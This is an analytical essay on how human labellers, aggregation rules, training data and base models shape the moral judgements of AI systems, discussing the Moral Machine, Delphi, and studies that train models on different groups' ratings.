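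They also argue that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in their system, because of a property they call swap-dominance. Braking swap-dominates swerving if, for every ranking that puts braking above swerving, at least as many people hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with the two exchanged. When one option swap-dominates all the others, practically any reasonable voting rule, including Borda and Copeland, accepts it as a winner. In the averaged model, the option with the highest utility always swap-dominates all the others.

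The proof is correct, but it applies to the averaged model, and a real population can differ from that model. Of our 100 labellers, 55 rank the options brake, swerve, continue, and the other 45 rank them swerve, continue, brake. Nobody holds either ranking with brake and swerve exchanged, so neither brake nor swerve swap-dominates the other, and the voting rules can disagree. The averaged model can't represent this population because it treats everyone as having the same weights plus noise. The voting rules agree in the fourth step because the third step has already removed the disagreement between people.

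*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the argument with a different kind of dominance, in which one option dominates another if a majority prefers it. It finds that the same option wins and treats this agreement as a justification for choosing that option. I think the agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the result relies on the same kinds of preference model.

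### How well the averaging worked

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging by comparing the averaged model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas with a sampling-based estimate of the Borda winner across the individual voters' models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging seems to be a good shortcut to Borda scoring for these voters.

But the test doesn't show that the system chose what the voters would have chosen. Both results it compared came from the same models of individual voters, each based on about 14 answers. The researchers also ran simulations with 20 invented voters, whose true preferences they knew. With ten features, 30 comparisons per voter found the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 92.4%. With 20 features, closer to the Moral Machine's 23, the figure for 30 comparisons was only 74.6%.

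Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers per visitor may be too few, and that visitors may have clicked without much thought. They expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many people. Averaging does cancel random noise, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent labellers are biased in particular directions, which averaging doesn't correct. A related project did better by asking fewer people more questions. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of a Pittsburgh food charity compared ways of allocating donations. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

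### What averaging does to a minority

Averaging people's weights can leave a minority with no influence over decisions. Suppose 70% of people give a weight of 1 to protecting pedestrians at the passengers' expense, and 30% give it a weight of −1. The average is 0.4, so a self-driving car that uses it protects the pedestrians every time the two groups disagree.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, work out what happens between full agreement and full opposition. They treat each group's weights as an arrow, so that the angle between two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. The minority's share of the disputed cases is then

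$$\frac{\angle(\theta_C, \theta_A)}{\angle(\theta_D, \theta_A)}$$

where $\theta_A$ is the majority's arrow, $\theta_D$ the minority's and $\theta_C$ the average. If the groups disagree about half of all cases, a 30% minority gets its way in 26% of the disputes. If they disagree about five cases in six, it gets its way in 13%, and if they disagree about everything it never does. The minority loses influence as its views become more distinct, which is when it would have most reason to want some.

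The calculation assumes two groups, with everyone in each group thinking alike, and cases that vary evenly in every direction. The effect may be fairly small for the Moral Machine, since the demographic groups Awad and colleagues compared mostly leaned the same way. It would be larger on questions where communities hold opposite views.

People might also exaggerate their weights once they understood the system. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always offset whatever the minority reports. If the two sides' reports ever stabilise, the majority wins every dispute.

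Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate, but with two groups the majority wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following their preferences gives people no reason to lie and is proportional, so a 30% minority would win 30% of disputes. Economists have tended to find this unattractive because it leaves so much to chance, and I doubt many people would accept a self-driving car that made decisions this way.

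### Keeping the disagreement

More recent models try not to discard disagreement. Most of those that predict each labeller separately share a design that *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes. A shared encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small predictor for each labeller turns those numbers into that person's likely label. The idea goes back at least to 2013, when Cohn and Specia treated labellers as related tasks so that their model could learn about one person partly from others who label similarly.

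In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan apply this design to moral labels. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained labellers had marked for five moral concerns, such as care and purity, with three to eight people labelling each tweet. The simpler of their two models adds a personal adjustment to shared scores:

$$p_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}(l_i + B_j)$$

Here $l_i$ holds the scores of tweet $i$ for three possible labels (virtue, vice or absent), $B_j$ holds three adjustments for labeller $j$, and the softmax function turns their sums into probabilities. Someone who rarely sees a moral issue in a tweet gets a positive adjustment for "absent". The larger model gives each labeller a full set of weights on the features of the text, so it can represent two people reacting to different things in the same tweet.

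A standard model with no personal layer had an F1 score of 62.6 out of 100 at predicting individual people's labels. F1 penalises both false alarms and misses. The simple adjustments raised this to 66.8 and the larger model to 72.8. The gains were biggest for authority, loyalty and purity, where the labellers agreed least.

It is less clear that the simpler model had learned anyone's moral outlook. It did about as well when the researchers replaced its adjustments with figures for how often each labeller used each label, which suggests that much of what it learned may have been the labellers' habits in choosing labels.

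The larger model also did substantially worse at giving each tweet a single label. The researchers produced that label by averaging the model's predictions for all 23 labellers. Different groups of labellers had seen quite different tweets, so the model often had to predict how people would judge tweets unlike any they had labelled. *Learning Moral Diversity* acknowledges that many applications need a single label and have no particular labeller to imitate.

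Soft labels also have a drawback. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained models to detect sexism in several Arabic dialects. Soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the labellers' answers on contested comments, but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models also treated more comments as contested than the labellers had. They were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at predicting which comments people would disagree about.

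For preference data, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose replacing the single reward with a range of rewards for each option. Brake would presumably get a wide range, since 55 people rank it first and 45 last, and swerve a narrower one. A developer could flag brake as contested and look into why. A cautious developer could also have the system choose the option whose lowest reward is highest, which would be swerve.

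A chatbot can use this extra information well. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between covering the range of views on an issue, answering from a viewpoint the user specifies, and giving each answer as often as people in a population do. A car can do the first two only when talking with its passengers. In an emergency it has to brake, swerve or continue, and even a perfect model of all 100 labellers would not determine which it should do.

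The car could choose by a lottery based on the labellers' views, but this also requires a rule for setting the odds. Following a randomly chosen labeller would make the car brake 55% of the time and swerve 45%. Halpern and colleagues favour a maximal lottery, which picks the mix of options that no other mix would beat in a majority vote. It splits the probability between options when majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Here braking beats both other options, so the car would brake every time.

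## The Delphi model and the outlook of its labellers

Delphi offers unusually good evidence on whether a model takes on its labellers' outlook, because its developers published most of the details of its training and outside researchers have given it questionnaires that measure people's moral views. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, put Delphi online in October 2021. Visitors typed in an act or a question, and Delphi returned a label (good, neutral or bad) with a few words such as "it's rude". The site received over four million queries, and a journal article about the project appeared in 2025.

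### What the Norm Bank contains

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by training Google's T5 on common-sense questions and then on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements made mainly by educated, white crowdworkers in the US. A version trained without the common-sense questions did almost as well, matching the labellers on whether an act was bad 93.3% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the full version.

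The Norm Bank combines older datasets. The largest by far is Social Chemistry 101, which contains rules of thumb. For Moral Stories, workers took a rule from Social Chemistry and wrote one action that follows it and one that breaks it. Social Bias Frames contains posts from social media and hate sites, which workers marked for offensiveness. Scruples contains pairs of acts, with the less ethical one labelled. ETHICS contains short everyday scenarios and leaves out divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, so Delphi could not learn the labellers' views on those topics from it.

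| Dataset | Examples in the Norm Bank | Share | Reported facts about the labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1,449,134 | 87% | 137 people, 89% white, 80% with some college education |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 9% | 77% white, 89% with some college education |
| Scruples | 28,296 | 2% | None |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | 2% | 82% white, average age 36 |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | 1% | None |

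Published accounts list these sources differently. Fraser and colleagues (2022) name all five. The 2025 article leaves Scruples out of its main text but includes it in its methods section. Scruples supplied only the comparisons between two acts, a feature the developers withdrew soon after the release.

In Delphi's dataset of 1.7 million judgements, 87% comes from rules that 137 people wrote and software rewrote in several forms. The stories in another 9% start from rules that the same people wrote. So if Delphi has its labellers' outlook, it is mostly the outlook of those 137 people.

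### How closely Delphi matches people

The best-known figure for Delphi is 92.8% agreement with people on examples it had not seen in training. Jiang and colleagues obtained it by showing a random sample of Delphi's written answers to new crowdworkers, three per answer, and asking whether each answer was plausible. This test is fairly generous, because people can find an answer plausible even if they would not give it themselves.

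A stricter test compares Delphi's label with the original labeller's. On acts and situations, the two matched 80.4% of the time when the choices were "good", "neutral" and "bad". Merging "good" with "neutral" raised this to 93.5%, so about two-thirds of the mismatches were between those two labels. Always choosing the more common of the two remaining labels would have scored 66.1%. Delphi scored 88.7% on 259 situations that the developers wrote, many with details that change the verdict (mowing the lawn late at night, but in the middle of nowhere).

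Jiang and colleagues reached their 86.9% agreement by training a smaller version of T5 on a thousandth of the training data, so the full-sized model might have reached it with even less.

Jiang and colleagues also compared Delphi with general-purpose models. GPT-3 scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with 30 examples, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. These comparisons show that training on moral labels helped at the time, but we can't use them to predict how today's models would do.

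### Human rights and table manners

To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people. This gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted each rejection as a failure, and Delphi rejected 1.3% of the sentences, or about 105.

The failures mostly concerned poor people and people from particular countries. Delphi failed on 6.1% of the sentences about socio-economic groups, with poor, homeless and lower-class people faring worst. The rate was 3.0% for people from particular continents and 1.8% for people from particular countries, led by North Korea, Iran and China. The test included 67 countries, so the country category had the most failures, about 46. Delphi had no failures for gender or sexual orientation, perhaps partly because its developers had included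 Social Bias Frames to counter prejudice.

Some of these failures may reflect facts about the world rather than prejudice. People from North Korea, for example, can't freely leave their country. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the failure rate fell to 0.2%, or about 15 sentences. Those 15 are better evidence of bias, though a few could still be comprehension errors.

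Delphi also misjudged many customs outside the US. It labelled eating with the left hand in India "normal", when many people there consider it unclean and offensive. A labeller pool living almost entirely in the US would produce this kind of error. But Delphi labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, and Jiang and colleagues note that they had not trained it for this. This distinction probably came from T5's original training text.

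Other outputs are hard to attribute to anybody. Delphi labelled practising the drums "okay" at 12:15 pm and "rude" at 12:30 pm. It also labelled genocide "okay" if it creates jobs. The labellers presumably believed neither, so a model can reproduce most of a group's judgements and still make some that the whole group would reject.

### Two repairs and whose values they add

Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of correcting Delphi: adding labels about social justice and adding written moral rules. Both were inspired by the philosopher John Rawls's view that, in ethics, common judgements and principles should be tested against each other.

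To make Delphi+, a version trained on more labels, the researchers took 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the website. They used keywords to find roughly 13,000 on gender, 16,000 on race and 30,000 on other identities, and added frequent questions on other topics. At least three crowdworkers saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. This produced about 200,000 new training examples.

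Failures on the human-rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, while accuracy on the Norm Bank barely changed. The largest drop was for socio-economic groups, from about 30 failed sentences to 10. On the sentences with "should", where failures are better evidence of bias, failures fell only from about 15 to 11.

Delphi+ adds the values of several groups. Visitors to the website wrote the questions, and new crowdworkers judged them. The researchers decided that questions about identity deserved extra attention and chose the keywords that marked a question as being about identity. The original labellers probably still influenced borderline cases, because the new workers started from Delphi's answer and changed it only if they thought it was wrong.

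Delphi-Hybrid, the version with written rules, uses ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the morality that most thoughtful people already use. The principles include not killing, not causing pain and not deceiving. Given "performing genocide if it creates jobs", the software splits it into parts and has GPT-3 reword it. Delphi then labels the original, the rewordings and the parts. Another model lists likely causes and effects of the act, and the software searches these for words connected with Gert's principles to produce further labels.

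Some of these labels will contradict others, so the software chooses which to keep by maximising

$$\sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{(i,j)} x_{ij}, \qquad x_{ij} \le 2 - x_i - x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the software keeps label $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the label's weight. The second sum adds one point for each pair of labels that contradict each other, unless the software keeps both. The final answer is the majority verdict among the labels it keeps.

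Delphi's labels for the original sentence and its rewordings each have a weight of 3, and each rule has a weight of 1. Suppose Delphi labels the genocide "okay" and four rules label it "bad". Keeping all five labels scores 7, and so does keeping only Delphi's. Dropping only Delphi's label scores 8 (four for the rules and four for the contradictions avoided), so the software drops it and answers "bad". With three rules against Delphi, all three options would tie at 6.

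Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on morally charged questions that were difficult for Delphi, and 2.0 points less accurate on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues say they used Gert's principles to show that the method works, without endorsing the principles, and that other rules could replace them.

The rules reflect the values of both Gert and the engineers who turned ten short principles into software. For example, one rule treats killing as "neutral" if the act seems more about protecting life than taking it. Many people would accept this and some would strongly object. But because the rule is written down, a critic can find it and ask the developers to defend it, which is much harder with a pattern learnt from 1.7 million examples. Crowdworkers also kept considerable influence over the result. The developers chose the weights that worked best on their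 development data and measured success on the difficult questions by the majority view of five crowdworkers.

### Three questionnaires

The human-rights test checked Delphi against a standard that its developers had chosen. Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council of Canada, wanted to know which moral principles Delphi had learned, whether or not they were good ones. They predicted that its answers would generally resemble the views of young, English-speaking North Americans. They had access to Delphi only through its website, so they adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use with people.

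People answer these questionnaires on six- or seven-point scales, but Delphi had only three labels. The researchers therefore turned each item into several sentences and counted how often Delphi's labels matched those of someone who held the principle in question. For the first two questionnaires, a match generally earned one point, a neutral label half a point and the opposite label nothing.

The 44-item Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale measures how far someone bases morality on autonomy (individual rights and freedom), community (social duties and hierarchy) or divinity (religion and purity). The researchers wrote ten sentences for each item, five about whether an act is right or wrong and five about whether the consideration matters. Delphi scored highest on autonomy, followed by divinity and then community. Younger Americans also tend to rely mainly on autonomy.

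The individual answers were less consistent than the averages. Acts that accord with scripture scored 10 out of 10 for divinity, but acts that are religious traditions scored 3.5. Delphi gave negative answers both to the claim that a religious tradition can never be wrong and to the claim that it may be wrong.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of its 30 items ask what is relevant to right and wrong, and Fraser and colleagues treated these as before. The other half ask whether people agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history". In early trials, Delphi accepted every statement and rejected almost every direct opposite, which would have made the five concerns look equally important. So the researchers added milder contrary statements, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history", and measured how consistently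 Delphi rejected those.

Care and fairness scored highest. Authority, purity and loyalty scored somewhat lower, with loyalty last. Because half of the items depended on how Delphi handled words like "rarely" and "sometimes", I trust the gap between the top two and the rest more than the exact order.

The nine items of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale cover impartial beneficence, the view that everyone's welfare counts equally, and instrumental harm, the view that harming someone can be justified for a greater good. Fraser and colleagues turned each item into one sentence about doing what a utilitarian would want and another about refusing. Delphi rated every act of impartial beneficence as acceptable, such as sacrificing your own leg to save a stranger's life, but rated every act of instrumental harm as unacceptable, including torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.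 Its labels for refusing were mostly neutral, so it rated causing harm as worse than allowing it.

### Answers that do not fit

Fraser and colleagues then tested Delphi on short stories from psychology experiments and found that it applied the same principles to particular cases only some of the time.

A model that follows a principle against instrumental harm should reject diverting a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five. Delphi labelled this "ok", but gave negative judgements of pushing a large man off a bridge to stop the streetcar and of sacrificing one person for others in eight further dilemmas. The researchers suggest that the difference may arise because "push him" sounds more violent than "pull the switch". If so, Delphi's outputs depended partly on wording, and the principle describes them only roughly.

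Five other stories described acts that are disgusting but harm nobody, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it. Psychologists have found that people who base morality on autonomy and harm are unlikely to condemn these acts. Delphi judged all five acts to be wrong, which is closer to what one would expect from someone who cares a lot about purity or community.

Delphi also labelled 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention wrong, including putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. A group of 330 people had given these acts an average wrongness rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The way the developers prepared the data may partly explain the discrepancy. They deliberately mixed etiquette with morality because they think there is no coherent line between the two, and Delphi's "bad" label covers "it's rude" and "it's gross" as well as "it's wrong". A labeller could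 therefore disapprove of the salad without thinking it immoral, and the label would not record the difference.

### Whether the labellers explain the pattern

Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's morality tends to mirror that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, like most of the people who labelled its data. The main questionnaire results fit this conclusion, which is more credible because the researchers had predicted them. But the evidence linking Delphi's morality to that of its labellers is indirect, because none of them filled in the questionnaires.

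The argument about the labellers' outlook combines two sets of group statistics. US crowdworkers tend to be younger, better educated and more liberal than the population, and people with those traits tend to give less weight to loyalty, authority and purity. None of the datasets recorded the labellers' politics. This matters most for the utilitarianism scale, because scores on it don't correlate with age or education but do differ by party. Democrats are more likely to accept impartial beneficence, and Republicans to accept instrumental harm. Demographics also predict individuals' labels poorly, so the 137 people behind most of the Norm Bank could have held moral views quite unusual for their age and education.

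In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested the link more directly. They chose 300 situations from Social Chemistry on which people might disagree and asked 612 volunteers to rate them. They averaged each group's ratings and calculated how well these averages correlated with the original labels, with Delphi's outputs and with GPT-4's. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

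| Group of volunteers | Ratings given | Original labels | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| From Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| From Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| From Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| College-educated | 4,489 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Education below high school | 406 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
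| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Aged 20–30 | 4,066 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Aged 30–40 | 870 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The labels agree best with the judgements of white, college-educated people from English-speaking countries, and the labellers largely fit that description too. Santy and colleagues take this resemblance as a sign that labellers' backgrounds shape a dataset. Delphi shows roughly the same pattern, though less clearly, but it matched people from Baltic countries better than English speakers.

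I think the table overstates the tilt. Averaging many people's ratings reduces noise, so a large group's average will correlate better with the labels than a small group's, even if both hold the same views. Volunteers from English-speaking countries gave about 28 ratings per situation, while those from Latin America gave less than one. Whether volunteers were grouped by country, education, ethnicity or age, the group with the most ratings also had the highest correlation with the original labels. Group size can't explain everything, since the small Confucian and Baltic groups also had high correlations, but a fair comparison would use equal numbers from each group.

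GPT-4 has much the same tilt as Delphi, although OpenAI trained it separately. The labellers may therefore matter less than the English-language text that both models learnt from. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI also used paid labellers and GPT-4's training text may have included Social Chemistry, which is public.

It's also unclear whose labels Fraser and colleagues were measuring. The website was running Delphi+, a repaired version of the model, by the time Jiang and colleagues wrote their longer account, so the questionnaires may have tested that version. An early version of the website responded to "aborting a baby" with "it's murder", while the version that Fraser and colleagues used responded "it's acceptable". The developers had updated the system between the two, and the people who wrote the original rules of thumb had no part in that.

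Delphi's outputs resemble the views of people like its labellers, but a model encodes a group's values only if its outputs would have differed with another group's labels. Nobody tested this for Delphi by training a second version on the answers of, say, older Americans or people in India. Scores for T5 before its moral training would also have helped to separate the labels' influence from the base model's, but Fraser and colleagues had none. Such experiments should be feasible, since Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, provide the training code and offer the Norm Bank to anyone who fills in a form. The main expense would be paying a different group of people to write the rules of thumb.

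## What changes when only the labellers change

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali and colleagues trained copies of the same chatbots on different groups' ratings and compared what the copies wrote. Nobody trained a second Delphi on another group's labels to make a similar comparison.

The prompts all concerned gender and came from existing collections of hostile or biased questions. A chatbot without safety filtering answered them, sometimes after being told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. In late 2024 and early 2025, 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rated five of the 1,761 replies for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in all. Each person's five replies came at random from the same pool, so worse replies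 would probably not explain harsher ratings from one group.

### Three pairs of groups

The researchers then fine-tuned seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups being compared. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the higher-rated of two replies. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, gave each new reply a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and a yes or no for emotional awareness.

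| Groups | Quality | Gap in the ratings | Gap between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | Men's odds of a higher rating were 18% lower | 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | Conservatives' odds were 27% higher | 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | Black participants' odds were 44% higher | 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings |

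The rating gaps are differences in odds, which makes them look larger than they are. If half of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would. Men were also less likely to see stereotyping, and people in their fifties found the replies less helpful than the youngest participants did. Conservative and Black participants gave higher ratings for sensitivity. Ratings did not differ significantly between Germany and the US on any of the five scales. This fits the Moral Machine's results, which place both countries in the Western cluster.

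The gaps between the trained models are small too. A difference of 0.049 in emotional awareness means that GPT-4o-mini counted about five more replies in every hundred as aware. Models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models trained on the other groups' emotional-awareness ratings did not differ significantly in toxicity. But training on one quality can change the other. When Ali and colleagues trained on everyone's toxicity ratings, emotional awareness rose by 0.068, almost as much as the 0.083 they got by training on emotional awareness itself.

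### What the gaps could mean

Conservative and Black participants rated the replies higher for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This may be because generous raters distinguish less between replies, which leaves a model less to learn from. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini's standard of emotional awareness is closer to that of liberal and White raters, in which case it would give higher scores to models trained on their ratings, whatever the other groups thought of the results.

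Two human experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's scores and agreed with about 85% of them. That is good enough if its mistakes are random, since they would average out over many replies, but it can't rule out a consistent bias of a few percentage points, which would be enough to produce these gaps. Ali and colleagues could have addressed this by asking liberals and conservatives to rate the new replies from both models, but they did not. We therefore know that the outputs changed with the raters, but not whether each group would prefer the model trained on its own ratings.

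The effects were consistent across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same people, so they were not independent repetitions of the experiment. The study had only 138 Black participants, who gave about 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If these participants, or the replies they were given to rate, happened to be unusual, every model would show the result. With so few ratings spread over 1,761 replies, the training sets from Black and White participants probably consisted mostly of different replies. Training on two random halves of a single group would have shown how large a gap chance alone produces.

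It is also unclear how far each group had a shared view to pass on. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. For toxicity, it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. Coyne argues that low agreement counts against labels only when the labellers are supposed to be tracking the same thing, such as a fact or the designers' policy. If the aim is to find out what a population thinks, disagreement is part of the answer. That seems right, so the low alphas don't discredit the ratings. But they make "women's values" a loose description of what a model learned from several hundred women who often disagreed.

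The participants rated toxicity and emotional awareness, not moral dilemmas such as whom a car should spare or who should lose power first. These qualities overlap with morality, but a reply can be rude without being morally wrong. The experiment suggests that changing the raters probably changes a model somewhat, and a question that divides people more sharply might produce a larger effect.

### The engineers' choices

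Ali and colleagues also kept the raters the same and tried five ways of merging their toxicity ratings. All five reduced toxicity compared with the untrained models, but by very different amounts. The number of labels in the table follows from the size of the dataset and the share of replies on which raters disagreed.

| Method | Labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
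| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement works about 53% better than majority voting, and that disagreement is a safety signal. But keeping every rating gives the model three times as many labels as a majority vote does, and they don't report trying to equalise the amount of data. The poor result for unanimous replies may be mostly due to a shortage of examples.

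Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both produce one label per reply. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority voting, which did barely better than using a single rater. With about three raters and five possible answers, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. So majority voting probably loses useful information here, though the 53% figure also reflects the effect of having less data.

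The rating scale mattered less. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the same ratings were collapsed to three points and 0.198 when they were collapsed to two. The two-point version also dropped every neutral rating, so it again had less data. The training algorithm mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and a rival method, GRPO, reduced it by only 0.020.

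Moving from majority voting to keeping every rating changed toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. In this experiment, someone worried about whose values a chatbot has would have learned more from what the engineers did with the ratings than from who gave them.

### A panel that resembles the public

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) started from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between people and chatbots that records who rated each reply. They drew a panel of 145 by lottery from PRISM's self-selected raters, with quotas that matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. They trained Meta's Llama models on either the panel's preferences or all the raters' preferences, and compared the results against 75 principles that a separate, representative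 panel of Americans had produced.

The models trained on the panel came first under all six ways of combining the rankings, and their advantage grew with model size. They had less training data than the models trained on everyone, so the amount of data can't explain the result. Differences in the conversations might explain it, because the panel's members had not held the same ones as everyone else. Some panel members also lived outside the US, although the panel matched US demographics.

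A second version avoids the problem with the conversations. It kept everyone's data but gave each rater a weight equal to their chance of being drawn for the panel:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i L_i(\theta)$$

Here $L_i$ is the model's average error on rater $i$'s preferences, $\pi_i$ is that rater's chance of selection, and $k$ is the size of the panel. This equals the average result over repeated draws of the panel. The weighted models did better than the unweighted ones but worse than those trained on the panel alone. The 75 principles came from members of the public, so this is somewhat better evidence than Ali and colleagues have that changing the raters moves a model in a direction the intended group would endorse.

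### What the base model brings

A model's values may come from labellers, but they may also come from the general text it first learned from, example answers that other models wrote, or principles that its developer wrote down.

The best evidence on general text is *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). Developers usually build a reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training, from an existing language model. In earlier work, some of the same researchers took two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, and used each to score every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "freedom" highest.

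Christian and colleagues found the same pattern across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Models built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was already present in the base models' word probabilities, before any preference training.

They then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, varying only the base model. In one run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma, and even that many did not close the gap with Qwen, a third base model. Ali and colleagues had 5,475 toxicity ratings. The base model can't explain the gaps they found between groups, because they trained the same base models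 on each group's ratings, but it probably explains much of what the resulting models had in common.

The standard formula for this kind of training shows why a base model's influence persists:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The trained model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is the base model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward $r$. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the training, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose one base model is three times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and the reverse is true of another. If the reward for "love" is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 1, training multiplies the odds of "love" by about 2.7 in both models. After training, the first model still slightly favours "freedom", while the second favours "love" by about eight to one.

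In practice the reward also depends on a base model, so the base model's leanings can enter twice. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect, in which reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they learned from.

The researchers tested only one-word answers and tracked only two broad kinds of value through training. Still, the experiment produced different values from the same labels, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply learns what its labellers prefer.

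### What machine-written examples bring

A model usually goes through another stage between training on general text and training on preference labels, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through this stage and the next in *Value Drifts*. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 divisive topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

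One study compared two popular datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca consists of machine-generated tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. On immigration, training a small Llama model on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly early in training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, and nobody had chosen either for the views on immigration it contained.

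Bhatia and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude that later training on standard preference data hardly changes a model's stances. In their own results, the probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by 0.20 with one training method and by 0.27 with another, which is more than the change Alpaca produced on immigration. They convincingly attribute the smaller changes to the usual datasets, in which the preferred and rejected replies mostly take the same stance and differ in style.

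To test this, the researchers had a model write opposing replies to 9,453 prompts and marked one side as preferred. DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive replies were preferred, but moved the model only part of the way towards opposition when they swapped the labels. PPO, an older method that penalises large departures from the starting model, barely moved the model in either direction.

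Labellers can pass on a value only if the replies they compare differ on it, and they rarely choose those replies. In Ali and colleagues' study, the replies came from instructions as different as promoting equality and believing in patriarchy. This may be part of why their raters had any measurable effect.

Developers can also write down the values they want. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model compares replies against a list of written principles and produces the preference labels that people would otherwise give. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses disagreement among the people affected. None of these experiments varied only the principles, so how much the principles influence the model is still unknown.

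### Finished models compared with people

Any of these sources could cause a finished model to disagree with the public. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a student copying an exam answer or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Each model rated how wrong each behaviour was from 0 to 4, and Kirgis compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

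On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. The gap was largest for loyalty. At almost every company, the judgements of larger and more capable models differed more from the public's than those of smaller models did.

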